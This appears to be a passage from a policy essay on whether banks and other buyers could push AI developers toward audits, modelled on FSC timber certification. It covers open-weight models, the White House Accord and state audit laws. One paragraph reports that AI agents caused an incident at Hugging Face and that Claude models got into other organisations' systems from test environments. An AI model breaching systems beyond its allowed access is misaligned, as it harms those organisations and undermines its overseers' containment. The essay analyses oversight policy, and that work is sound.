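A developer could still sell different versions, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or stop selling to strict customers and sell directly to the public. A condition set by American and European banks also wouldn't reach a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home. *Frontier AI Auditing* names China as the most notable country that builds many leading systems but lags in having outsiders assess them.

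Partial adoption of a standard would also do less good in AI than in timber. Each hectare that loggers leave standing is a gain even if they clear another, but a criminal who wants help with hacking needs only one supplier without safeguards. Suppose 1,000 criminals try to use AI for an attack, and 10% would succeed with a leading model that has no safeguards. Buyers then make every leading developer install perfect safeguards. If the best remaining model gives the criminals a 4% chance of success, the number of successful attacks falls from 100 to 40. That reduction lasts only until a model outside the rule becomes as capable as the leading ones were. The number then returns to 100 unless defences have improved in the meantime.

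The amount of time depends largely on open-weight models. At the end of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the general index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, with 58 points. Xiaomi said its new open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, ahead of two other open models, SiliconANGLE reported that month. The gap of about 12 points doesn't convert directly into months, and a general index may not reflect how useful a model is to an attacker.

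A bank can refuse to run an open model, but that doesn't stop other people from downloading and using it. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposed incident reports. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, it can't see what people do with them, so it would have nothing to report.

### Harm before a sale

An AI model can do harm before its release, but that doesn't by itself rule out certification. Logging also does its damage before anybody sells the wood, and FSC deals with this by certifying the forest instead of the plank. A certificate for a finished agent, such as AIUC-1, is like a certificate for the plank. A buyer worried about unreleased models would need a certificate for the developer's whole operation, including its training runs, tests and internal use.

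Such harm has already occurred. Besides the incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A bank could refuse to buy a developer's public model unless an outsider also checks how the developer contains its unreleased ones. OpenAI's proposal includes regular assessments of powerful models used internally, but its compulsory government test would apply only before a public release.

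This leverage lasts only as long as the developer wants the bank's money. A timber company has little reason to cut logs it won't sell, but an AI developer can use a model for its own research without selling access. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some developers don't prioritize business customers or any outside use, and gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example. Buyers can't threaten that company with lost sales. A developer that does sell may also come to value its best model more for research than as a product. It could then keep that model in-house and sell a weaker one that passes every test.

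### Whether audit laws or the White House accord could supply a certificate

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to do four things:

1. Monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
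2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord comes closer to FSC's approach than AIUC-1 does, because it covers training as well as products. It also applies to several major rivals at once, so none has to bear the cost alone. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire the outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

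A buyer would have trouble comparing audit results. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to meet and develop standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding firm and another could hire one that had helped design the controls it was checking, and both would keep the promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these questions open.

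The auditors' reports go to the developer's board, so a bank would have to ask for a copy, as it does with a SOC 2 report. The bank would also need to know what the auditor did and didn't examine. The accord is voluntary, so a company could leave it without legal penalty. A purchase contract could add a penalty by letting the bank cancel without paying if the audits stopped.

Laws may produce better certificates, though slowly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that in June 2026 Connecticut created a pilot programme in which independent organisations will verify whether AI systems meet safety goals set by the state. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on laws in California, New York and Illinois and override the states' rules on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the state rules before federal tests exist, there could be a period with neither.

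Khan also questions whether AI needs a private auditing industry. Private assessors make sense when a government has thousands of companies to inspect, but there are only about five leading AI developers. Government staff could test their models directly, without taking the developers' money. If the government published the results, a bank could make them a condition of purchase. OpenAI's proposal would have companies disclose the government's findings, but it would also let them release a model if the government missed its deadline. A bank that required the finished test could still refuse to buy that model until the results arrived.
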